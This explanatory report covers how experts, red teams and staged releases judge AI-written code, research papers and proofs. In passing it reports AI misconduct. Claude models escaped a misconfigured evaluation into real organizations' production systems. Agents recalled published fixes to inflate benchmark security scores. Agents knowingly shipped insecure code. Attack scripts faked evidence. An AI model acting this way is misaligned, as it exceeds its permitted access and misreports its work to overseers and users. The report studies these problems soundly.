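A more direct way to use expert judgment is to ask experts whether they would accept finished work that has passed its automatic checks. The share they reject shows how much a passing result overstates the quality of the work.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has twice had experts judge code that had passed its tests. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR staff read a small set of solutions. METR (2026) asked maintainers, the people who run a software project, to judge a much larger set. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues extended the idea to research papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026).

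| | METR, 2025 | METR, 2026 | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work judged | 15 solutions | 296 solutions | 2 papers |
| Judges | METR staff | 4 maintainers | Authors of unpublished papers on the same questions |
| Standard | Could the project merge this without substantial extra work? | Would you merge this? | Would you accept this at a top conference? |
| Did the judges know an AI wrote it? | Yes | METR didn't tell them | Yes |
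| Human work under the same judges | None | 47 solutions, 68% accepted | None |

### Code that passes its tests but not its reviewers

In the 2025 study, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' programmers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task. The agent passed those programmers' tests, which it never saw, in 38% of its runs. METR's staff read 15 of the solutions and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of those four.

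Zero out of four is limited evidence because the sample is small. Even if half of all passing solutions were good enough to merge, a sample of four would contain no mergeable ones about 6% of the time.

The 2026 study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A patch, or set of changes to the code, counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR hired four maintainers from three of the projects and showed them 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also received 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged.

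The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided every model's score by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

The adjustment is imprecise. With only 47 human patches, their true acceptance rate could be from about 54% to 80%, so the model in this example could score from 43% to 63%. The comparison also favors the human patches, because their authors had usually revised them after comments from colleagues, while each model got one attempt. So METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review.

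Tests can also reject valid work. OpenAI warns that this can happen when tests written for one particular fix are too strict. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue.

Neither study measured whether an expert would accept an entire program. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average in the 2026 study and over 500 in the 2025 study.

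### What the reviewers objected to

| Reason | The four passing solutions in 2025 | The 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong behavior | One did not do the task correctly | Some patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code |
| Missing tests or documentation | All four lacked adequate tests, and three lacked proper documentation | METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests |
| Poor fit with the codebase | Three had formatting or type errors, and two had other problems, such as wordy or brittle code | Some patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions |

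According to The Decoder, a technology news site, many of the 2026 rejections were for wrong behavior rather than style. Better tests of the assembled program could have caught some of these faults. A script can detect formatting violations and some missing tests, so a team can send such work back before anyone reads it.

Someone usually has to read the code to find poor fit. One task in the 2025 study was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji. The agent's version, which METR published, checks whether the string has zero characters, but an earlier line always adds one to the count, so the condition is never true. The function still returns the right answer for an empty string, and no test of its behavior would reveal the useless check.

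### Taste, disagreement and changing standards

The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written patches, although the projects had once merged them all. Much of this disagreement seems to be a matter of taste, since the maintainers rated the average human-written patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable.

METR tested whether taste also explains the gap for AI patches by counting a patch as accepted if a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human patches met this lower bar, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores, so finishing touches can't explain most of the gap.

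The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions was 18 percentage points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The study had only four judges, two for scikit-learn and one each for Sphinx and pytest, which is too few to tell whether a larger gap reflects a stricter project or a stricter judge. The two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches, so the study also can't show how often two experts would agree about the same patch. A future study could measure this by giving two judges some of the same patches.

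Some standards may matter less if agents maintain the code. *SlopCodeBench* gives this idea some support, since poor structure hardly predicted whether an agent would pass the next round's tests. METR considers the idea somewhat unlikely because documentation, tests and readable code generally become more useful as a project grows. A patch that breaks another feature is a defect regardless of who maintains the program.

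The models in both studies are now old. The closest later equivalent is FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition, a maker of coding agents, published in June 2026. Maintainers wrote its criteria for whether a patch is good enough to merge. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a software vendor's summary, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the hardest tasks, at 13.4%. We can't tell from this score whether the gap has narrowed since METR's studies, because FrontierCode uses different tasks and the score covers only its hardest ones.

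### Research papers with no test to pass

For many research questions, no program can decide whether an answer is good. The closest thing to passing a test is that the experiments ran and someone else can reproduce the numbers.

Kirgis and colleagues took one central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper from 1 to 6.

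The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. The authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first ideas similar to their own. But they scored the two papers 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

One question was how to detect that new data differ from the data a prediction model was trained on. The agent tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offer no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap", because a few failed designs don't rule out all the others.

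The other question was about the personas that language models adopt. David Africa, one of the original authors, called the choice of experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had picked the personality traits by hand. Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow.

More automatic review probably would not have fixed either paper. AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections, including that six failed designs did not justify a general claim, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They never started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unused. The AI reviews had listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

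Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had already settled on their own answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to produce a paper rather than simply report failure, which may have encouraged the overstated negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without human help.

Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But scores of 1 and 2 are far from borderline. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, although this agent found and used a more realistic dataset.

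### Mathematics, where a computer can check some of the work

A computer can check a mathematical proof if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Experts have to check the rest themselves.

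OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae credits outside experts.

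In late November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals. That number means little unless we know how many manuscripts experts have read closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

OpenAI's confidence in a proof can't replace an expert's reading of it. In February, the company attempted ten research problems from First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that after feedback from experts, OpenAI considered at least five of its proofs likely to be correct, but accepted that another, which it had been confident about, was wrong.

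Lean checks that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but someone has to check that the statement means what the paper claims. For example, a mistranslated theorem might apply only to whole numbers that are both above 5 and below 5. No such numbers exist, so Lean would accept a proof of any claim about them.

A milder mismatch occurred in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. This proof is not one of the 722 manuscripts. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes the code does contain a valid solution. But a mathematician who studies the paper is not reviewing the proof that the computer checked.

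Lean also cannot determine whether an argument is new. According to the blogger mvidmar, the mathematician Steven Miller has complained that an earlier Lean-checked proof from OpenAI reuses an argument from his 2016 paper without citing it. Whether or not he is right, Miller noticed the resemblance by reading the proof.

A correct proof is also less useful if nobody can follow it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a colleague tried to read one of the 722 papers and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. The number theorist Dongryul Kim had a more mixed reaction to the October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that the result spared Kim some technical difficulties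 in his own work, but that he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof.

Experts also have to decide which results are worth their time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof.

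Careful judging takes a lot of work, even for a small set of problems. For a later round of First Proof, paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade AI-written proofs, which Scientific American describes as a faster version of a process that usually takes half a year or more. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts whose formal proofs a computer had already checked using Lean. Experts could then have started with those results and spent their time judging whether they were new, important and clearly explained.

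## Attacks on whole systems built by AI

Unlike the maintainers who judged whether AI-written patches were good enough to accept, a red team asks what a hostile user could do with the finished system. Ordinary tests are a poor guide to this, because attackers look for requests that no honest customer would make.

### From the scope to the second attack

The planners of a red-team exercise first decide what the testers may attack and which adversary they should imitate. An anonymous visitor, a paying customer and a former employee with an old password can each reach different parts of a system.

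In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents attack a university's computer science network. The testers could attack 12 sections of the network, which held about 8,000 machines, and each tester got an ordinary student account. The rules banned destructive actions, and a researcher watched every agent and could stop it at any time.

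Testers next list the places where untrusted input can enter the system. Besides forms and uploaded files, these include web addresses, messages from other companies' servers and text that a user saved months ago. Testers then follow each input from one component to the next and identify what each component's code assumes about it.

Suppose the shop lets people buy without an account. The confirmation email links to a tracking page, and the link contains a long random code. Anyone with the code can see the order, including the buyer's name and address. This is a reasonable design because nobody can guess the code.

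Later, an agent adds product reviews. Only buyers may post one, so the agent stores each review with the tracking code of the purchase. The product page sends this code to every visitor's browser along with the review, which lets the page show a "verified purchase" label. The code doesn't appear on the screen, but visitors can inspect the data that their browsers receive:

`tracking code` → `review` → `public product page` → `tracking page` → `name and address`

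Tests confirm that the tracking page opens an order only with the right code and that the review feature lets only buyers post. Both features work as specified, but the tracking page uses the code as a password and the review feature uses it as an order number. The result is broken access control, the class of flaws that let people see or do things they shouldn't. The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns more generally that familiar weaknesses can combine into attacks that no individual defense stops.

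The testers still have to confirm the harm. They can place an order under an invented name and address, post a review, and check whether a visitor without an account can see that address. Running the attack is also more reliable than reading the code. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 judged security correctly 61% of the time from source code and 88% of the time from a record of what the program did under attack. But AI attackers can produce false evidence. Their system rejected 11% of its own attack scripts, sometimes because a script had replaced the function it was supposed to attack.

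Programmers can repair the shop by giving each review its own number. But visitors may already have copied the old tracking codes, so the shop also has to replace the code of every reviewed order. The testers then repeat the attack, rerun the ordinary tests and search all public pages for tracking codes, in case another feature exposes them. The owners must decide whether the tracking page should show a full address.

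Agents are unreliable at such repairs. *SecProbe* (2026) gave agents 353 tasks in finding and repairing vulnerabilities. No combination of model and agent software fully succeeded in more than 30% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 25%. The same model scored 76% on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), another test of finding and patching security bugs, where the leading model scored 80% in November. Results depend so much on the choice of tasks and the strictness of the grading that a team can't use either figure to predict how well an agent will repair the team's own system.

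### Testing function and security together

A useful experiment on the security of AI-built code must also check that the code works, because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. Three benchmarks check both in different ways.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) had language models write complete backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. Security experts wrote attacks for each application, and the benchmark runs them against the finished program. It also searches the program's files and database for unprotected passwords and other secrets.

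*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, in which agents add features to existing Python projects. Human programmers had originally built each feature with a vulnerability, which was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature, asked an agent to write it again and tested the new version for the original vulnerability. They gave the agent a general reminder to consider security, but included no security guidance in the description of the feature.

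In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave agents the tasks that human programmers were working on when they introduced memory errors into C or C++ projects. The researchers tested each result with an input known to trigger the original error, and scanned it for new weaknesses with a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it.

| | BaxBench | SusVibes | SecureVibeBench |
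|---|---|---|---|
| Work | A small backend written from scratch | A feature in an existing project | A change to an existing project |
| Tasks | 392 | 186 | 105 |
| Highest share that worked | 60% | 57.0% | 48.6% |
| Highest share that worked and passed the security checks | 35% | 12.9% | 23.8% |

Only BaxBench attacks a whole program, and its programs are small, each handling about two types of request. On average, the attacks succeeded against roughly half of the programs that worked. The models that wrote the programs date from 2024 and early 2025 and couldn't run or revise their code as an agent would.

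In SusVibes, the agent with the most working solutions used Claude 4 Sonnet, and about four in five of those solutions were insecure. One of them was a password check for the web framework Django. It returned immediately for accounts without a usable password, while the secure version does extra work so that every login attempt takes about the same time. An attacker could use the timing difference to learn which usernames exist. A test that checked only whether the function's answers were correct would not detect this.

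Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure from 11.8% to 15.1% (from 22 tasks to 28). It also slightly reduced the share that worked, whether or not they were secure.

Shafique and colleagues cite a figure of 23.8% from SecureVibeBench, which is the share of tasks in which the agent's change both worked and passed the security checks. The agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced working changes for 49 of 105 tasks, and 25 of those changes passed the security checks. The figure doesn't mean that agents write insecure code three-quarters of the time, because most of the other changes didn't work. Some of the working changes that failed the security checks may also have been safe, because about half of the static-analysis warnings that Chen and colleagues checked by hand were false alarms.

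SusVibes and SecureVibeBench also include only tasks on which a human programmer had made a security mistake, so the original programmers would score zero. The results show that agents often repeat known mistakes, but they don't measure how often agents' code is insecure in general or whether people do better.

### Results with newer models

Le and colleagues ran SusVibes again in 2026 and averaged the results over three kinds of agent software:

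| Model | Worked | Worked and secure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.1% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.8% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.5% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9% | 20.8% |

Between 25% and 30% of the working solutions were secure, compared with 21% for Claude 4 Sonnet in the original study. The newer models are much better at making features work but only a little better at making working features secure.

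*PRECEPT* (2026) suggests that the size of the surrounding project is part of the reason. Of the working solutions OpenAI's Codex wrote, 81 to 99% were secure on short exercises, but only 11 to 14% were secure on SusVibes tasks. Securing code in a large project often requires a check specific to that project, and an agent can't learn where to find it from general security advice.

The most recent results come from the security vendor Endor Labs, whose *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* listed a best functional score of 84.9% and a best security score of 24.0% in April 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 has since taken first place on both measures. In June, Compagna (2026) reported for Endor Labs that some security scores had been too high because agents had recalled the published fix or found traces of it in their workspace. The gap between functional and security scores remained after a correction.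 Endor Labs has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Le and colleagues found a similar gap.

Attacks can also help agents improve their code. When Le and colleagues gave agents a record of each successful attack and let them try again, the share of working and secure solutions on SusVibes rose by 3 to 5 percentage points. The type of feedback mattered a lot in a separate experiment on smaller programs. When a model read the source code and gave its opinion, its approval rate rose by 16 points over five rounds of repair, but the hidden-test score did not improve. With records of actual attacks, the approval rate rose by 33 points and the hidden-test score by 25.

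### Two hundred applications already online

Benchmarks can't show what happens when people put agents' programs online. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined 200 public web applications. (Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI and accepting the code with little review.) They searched GitHub for projects built with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions. They kept those in which AI had made the first version and at least 90% of the changes, then drew 200 at random from the 984 web applications that were online.

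Agents audited each application four times, using two models and two sets of instructions. The audits produced 11,150 reports, which described 2,125 distinct possible flaws. Another agent tried to confirm each one with a harmless probe, and two researchers examined those that remained. They agreed on 1,186 flaws, so 44% of the possible flaws were not confirmed.

Deng and colleagues found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 applications, and rated two-thirds of the flaws high or critical. Broken access control was the most common class and affected 64% of the applications. But the study didn't compare these applications with human-written ones, so it doesn't show that AI made them less secure. It also covers only open-source projects, some of which may have been little more than demonstrations.

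Many of the flaws could have been found without attacking the whole system. More than half broke a security rule that the user had never mentioned, such as checking permissions on the server. Another 50 came from unfinished work. In one case, an agent had put off writing the password check for a login page, and a careful reviewer of the login code would have noticed that it was missing.

Another 110 flaws arose because an agent protected one part of an application but not another. In one case, the agent added a key check to a new group of request handlers but left 11 older handlers unprotected. The new code was correct, so a reviewer would have had to look beyond the change to see the problem.

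Deng and colleagues then recreated the conditions that had led to 70 of the flaws and gave the same jobs to newer models. GPT-5.6 Terra reintroduced the flaw in 26% of runs. Asking for code that was "ready for production" lowered the rate to 11%, while asking the agent to review its own changes lowered it only to 24%. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than Terra. In about a fifth of all the runs that reintroduced a flaw, the agent had noted the risk and still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or comment.

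The best-documented public case concerns the databases behind sites that Lovable generated. A database's row-level security rules determine which records each user may read or change. According to an official vulnerability record cited by Deng and colleagues, CVE-2025-48757, these rules were too weak, so an attacker could access other users' data without logging in. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. A site with this flaw can appear to work perfectly because honest users request only their own records. Deng and colleagues don't say whether anyone used the flaw to steal data.

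They also found an unnamed live healthcare platform that exposed a large amount of customer information. A second flaw would have let an attacker take full control of the platform's server.

### Human and AI attackers

Lin and colleagues directly compared people and AI agents as attackers on a university network, though the network wasn't built by AI. The most successful agent system was ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model sends other agents to investigate different machines. They ran ARTEMIS once with GPT-5 alone and once with a mixture of models, and counted only the first ten hours of each run.

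| | Ten professionals | ARTEMIS, mixed models | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid findings | 3 to 13 each | 9 of 11 reported | 6 of 11 reported |
| Cost per hour | About $60 each | $59 | $18 |
| Overall rank among 15 | 1st, 3rd to 6th, 8th to 10th, 12th and 13th | 2nd | 7th |

The second-place finish and the $18-an-hour cost in the study's summary belong to different versions of ARTEMIS. The version that came second cost about as much as a professional. Nearly half of the $18-an-hour version's reports were wrong, while eight of the ten professionals made no false reports.

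*DeepsecBench*, a test by the software company Vercel, measures how well AI models find vulnerabilities in application code. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score in July 2026, finishing in less than four hours for $56. At that price, a team can afford to repeat the search after every major change, though people still have to check the reports.

Agents and people also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could take control of some Windows machines through a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS struggled with the interface and reported only minor faults there. It also mistook a failed login for a successful one because the page loaded normally afterwards. But it broke into an old server that every professional had missed. Their browsers would not load the server's outdated page, while ARTEMIS used a text command that loaded it anyway.

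Lin and colleagues later gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. So its main difficulty was finding the right places to look, and people who know a system well can help with that.

They are even more important for flaws in business logic, where the software does what its programmers intended but someone can abuse it. Suppose the shop gives new customers $10 off their first order, and a tester opens 50 accounts and collects 50 discounts. The code follows the written rule exactly. Only the owners can say whether they meant one discount per account, per person or per household, and how much abuse they will tolerate before making honest customers prove their identity. The university study provides little evidence about such cases because it mainly rewarded technical break-ins.

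### When the attackers find nothing

The ten professionals found 49 different flaws between them, but nobody found more than 13. Most of the flaws appeared in only one or two people's reports, which suggests that an eleventh tester would have found new ones. A shop that hired just one of the ten for ten hours would have learned of roughly a quarter of these flaws at best.

A red team's failure to find anything can be weak evidence that an application is sound. Imagine 1,000 applications like those in Deng and colleagues' study, of which 910 have a flaw. Suppose a red team finds something in 70% of the flawed ones. It will find nothing in the other 273 or in the 90 sound ones, so 75% of the 363 applications in which it finds nothing are flawed. Even if the team succeeded against 95% of the flawed applications, it would find nothing in 136 applications, and 46 of those, or about a third, would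 be flawed.

The team also can't apply the 3/*n* rule to its failed attacks, because a real attacker studies the system and chooses attacks the testers didn't try. Attackers also have more time. Lin and colleagues note that professional tests usually last one or two weeks, while a criminal can return for years.

A team can plant known faults to measure how much a red team misses, just as it can to test its AI reviewers. This works best for accidental flaws, since something built to hide a fault is harder to clear than something built carelessly. The owners should also ask the testers to list what they attacked, how long they spent on it and what they left out. If nobody tried to read another customer's order, a clean report is not evidence that a shop's tracking page keeps orders private.

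## Observation of live systems: staged release

Operators of a live system can watch what customers and attackers actually do, which testers and red teams have to guess. A staged release lets operators do this while few people depend on the new version. But this method finds faults by letting real users run into them, so somebody has to decide how much harm to accept to get that information.

### From copied traffic to every customer

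Suppose an agent has rewritten the shop's checkout. The lowest-risk first stage is shadow running, in which the new version receives a copy of every real order while the old version keeps serving customers. Operators compare the two versions' results and discard the new version's. The new checkout mustn't charge anyone, so they connect it to a simulated payment provider. Shadow running therefore doesn't test the new checkout with the real provider, or show how customers would react to its pages, since they never see them.

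Operators also have to confirm that the shadow version can't reach outside systems. Krentsel and colleagues describe three evaluation runs, out of 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, in which Claude models working on a simulated exercise got out of a misconfigured environment and into the production systems of three organizations. Those weren't shadow runs, but a similar misconfiguration would let a shadow checkout charge real cards.

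The next stage is a canary release, in which perhaps 1% of customers get the new version and the others serve as the control group. Operators should choose the 1% at random and keep each customer on the version they were assigned. If operators used only their own employees, any difference between the groups might come from the employees' habits. Bun's preview release was a looser form of canary, with no random choice of users. If the new version looks to be working well, operators widen the release in rings, for example to 10%, 50% and then all customers.

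A feature switch is a setting that turns one piece of installed code on or off for chosen customers. Operators can use one to withdraw the new checkout in seconds without reinstalling anything. But twenty independent switches allow more than a million versions of the program, and a customer may get one that nobody has tested.

Software can also decide whether to continue a release. Kayenta, a tool from Google and Netflix, collects the chosen measures, runs statistical tests on them and combines the results into a score. According to Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta*, Kayenta can then promote the new version, reject it or refer the decision to a person, depending on limits the team has set.

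### Four decisions to make beforehand

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its handbook for operators, asks for a way to give the new version to part of the service, a way to judge it, and a release process that acts on the judgment. In practice, a team has to settle four things before the release:

| Decision | What the shop might choose | A way to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Failed payments, page speed and charges per order | Counting only errors, which become rarer when retries charge people twice |
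| Thresholds | Withdraw if payment failures double, or after a single double charge | Setting limits so tight that harmless variation stops good versions |
| Waiting time | Three days at 1% | Moving on after an hour, before any queued charge is 24 hours old |
| Way back | A switch that restores the old checkout | Letting the new checkout save addresses in a format that the old one can't read |

No passing score suits every program. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to a release tool that works with Kayenta, suggests starting with 95 and adjusting it by experiment.

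It is easy to neglect planning for how to undo a release. Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute*, a Romanian news report, warns that returning to an earlier version can cause new problems if the update also changed a database. The shop could save addresses in both formats until it no longer needs the old checkout. It should also test switching back to the old checkout before the release, so that it can fix any fault in the switch before an emergency.

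### How many users a canary needs

Suppose 0.1% of payments fail with the old checkout and 0.2% with the new one. The operators want an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which statisticians call 80% power. They also accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two versions are equally good. The number of users needed in each group is about

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *p* is the average of the two failure rates and *d* is the difference between them. Here *p* is 0.0015 and *d* is 0.001, so each group needs about 24,000 users.

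The factor of 16 allows for chance variation in the measured rates. The standard error of the difference between two measured rates is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To keep false alarms at 5%, operators ignore any difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. For the measured difference to exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference *d* must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting *d* to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives a factor of 15.7, which rounds to 16.

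If the shop takes 20 orders a minute and sends 5% of them to the new checkout, collecting 24,000 orders there takes nearly 17 days. Using all the remaining customers as the control group roughly halves the wait, because such a large group adds very little random variation.

Rare failures need far more users:

| Old failure rate | Users per group to detect a doubling | Users per group to detect a fivefold rise |
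|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,400 | 290 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 24 million | 3 million |

A small canary release can reveal only large changes or common failures. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* treats the canary stage as a screen for severe faults, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, and leaves finer comparisons to later stages.

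The same formula gives the number of extra failures that occur before the doubling is detected. At a failure rate of 0.2%, 24,000 users experience 48 failures, about 24 more than with the old version. This number stays the same for rarer failures, because halving the failure rate doubles the number of users needed. A shop might accept 24 more failed payments to learn that its new software is worse, but no hospital should accept 24 more overdoses from an infusion pump.

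Failures that should never happen are easier to handle, since charging one customer twice is enough reason to stop the release. If the fault affects one order in a thousand, the 3/*n* rule gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 orders, provided someone is counting the charges on each order.

Tracking more measures, or checking them more often, also produces more false alarms. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, passes on a Google engineer's advice that extra measures can make the verdict on a new version more accurate but also add noise. If 20 independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless version has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. Operators who check a single measure ten times, and withdraw the version as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level, will reject about 19% of harmless versions. They can avoid this by using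 a stricter threshold for each check.

### What a healthy canary can hide

Some harm appears only after the canary has ended. A memory leak might take ten days to fill the machine's memory, and a team that releases every week would restart the program before anyone noticed. Observation also covers only the conditions that occur during the canary, so a canary in a quiet week doesn't test how the system handles the December sales. Krentsel and colleagues recommend deliberately causing faults beforehand to check that containment and recovery work.

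Withdrawing a version doesn't repair the harm it has already done. The shop can refund a double charge, but it can't recall an email that contained another customer's address. Krentsel and colleagues would require explicit human approval for irreversible or externally visible actions. If nobody is available to decide, they would limit the agent to actions that people can undo.

Other harm does not show up in the measures. When the shop's review feature exposed tracking codes, it caused no errors or slow pages, so a canary release would have looked healthy while visitors read strangers' addresses.

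Some faults appear only at full scale. Suppose the old checkout never retried a payment and the new one makes up to three attempts. The shop normally sends the payment provider 20 requests a minute, and the provider can handle 50. If a brief network fault makes every call time out, the new checkout sends three requests per order. With 5% of customers on the new version, the provider receives 22 requests a minute, and with 50% it receives 40, so the release could pass both of these stages. With all customers it receives 60, so it falls behind and replies late. The late replies cause more timeouts and retries, which can keep the provider overloaded after the network recovers.

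Evidence on how much canaries help comes mainly from companies that use them. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, an article promoting the tool Waze uses. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, write that CloudKitchens uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases. They regard canaries as a safeguard for when AI writes more of the code. They had not yet seen code quality fall, which they attribute to careful human inspection.

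### Turning a failure into a better test

A patch would end the shop's overload, but the next agent could make the same mistake. Krentsel and colleagues therefore propose an outer loop around the usual cycle of coding and testing, in which evidence from live use changes the requirements, the assumptions and the tests. For the overload, it would work like this:

1. The team saves the logs, settings and traffic records so that it can reproduce the failure.
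2. It works out what has to change. In this case, the simulated provider had unlimited capacity, so the assumed conditions were wrong.
3. It limits the simulated provider to 50 requests a minute, requires the shop to stay below that, and adds a test that interrupts the network under full load.
4. An agent revises the checkout until it passes both the old tests and the new one.
5. The team releases the new version in stages, with written conditions for stopping and a withdrawal procedure that it has tried.

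The team can also monitor the assumption directly. An alarm at 40 requests a minute would warn operators before the provider became overloaded. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that agents write such monitors, but warn that monitors based on incomplete requirements may have the same gaps. They want operators to review the monitors and add measurements from an independent source.

Monitoring has to continue after the release, because a correct program can fail when its environment changes. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs well on a graphics processor until a driver update leaves it with too little memory.

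Old lessons can become harmful too. A team that doubles a timeout to cope with a slow service should reverse the change once the service is fast again, and it shouldn't copy the longer timeout into a program that needs quick replies. Someone has to track why each rule exists and when to drop it. Krentsel and colleagues describe this upkeep as a research problem, and they have not tested the loop as a whole.

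### Surveys on AI and unstable releases

DORA, a research program at Google, surveys software professionals about how they release software. Nearly 5,000 people responded to the survey for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) in June and July of that year. DORA's two measures of instability are the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a withdrawal or an urgent fix, and the share that were unplanned and made in response to an incident.

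People who had adopted AI more fully reported more instability than otherwise similar people who had adopted it less. They also reported higher throughput, meaning that more changes reached users, or did so faster. In the 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% more instability and 1.5% less throughput, so only the throughput finding has reversed. DORA also tested the argument that faster repairs make up for more frequent failures and found no evidence for it, because instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout.

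These results don't establish that AI causes failures. DORA's summary says that AI "increases" instability, but a note in the same report explains that the results are comparisons between people, not proven effects. Teams under pressure to deliver quickly might both adopt AI and release carelessly. The adoption score combines reliance on AI, trust in it and habitual use, so it doesn't measure how much code AI wrote. Respondents also used chat and autocomplete more than agents.

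Harvey and DeBellis (2025), in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, attribute the instability to the volume of changes, which can overwhelm a team that lacks strong tests and fast feedback. This is plausible, but both measures are shares of deployments, so more changes raise them only if the average change is riskier or is checked less. At the company where He and colleagues found that output had doubled, the share of reverts did not rise.

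Careful staged release can make these figures look worse. If operators withdraw a canary that reached 1% of customers, it counts as a deployment that needed immediate intervention, just like one that took down the whole shop. In its corrections to the 2025 report, DORA discusses a related pattern, in which better internal platforms were associated with both better performance and more instability. It suggests that teams may take more risks when recovery is fast and easy.

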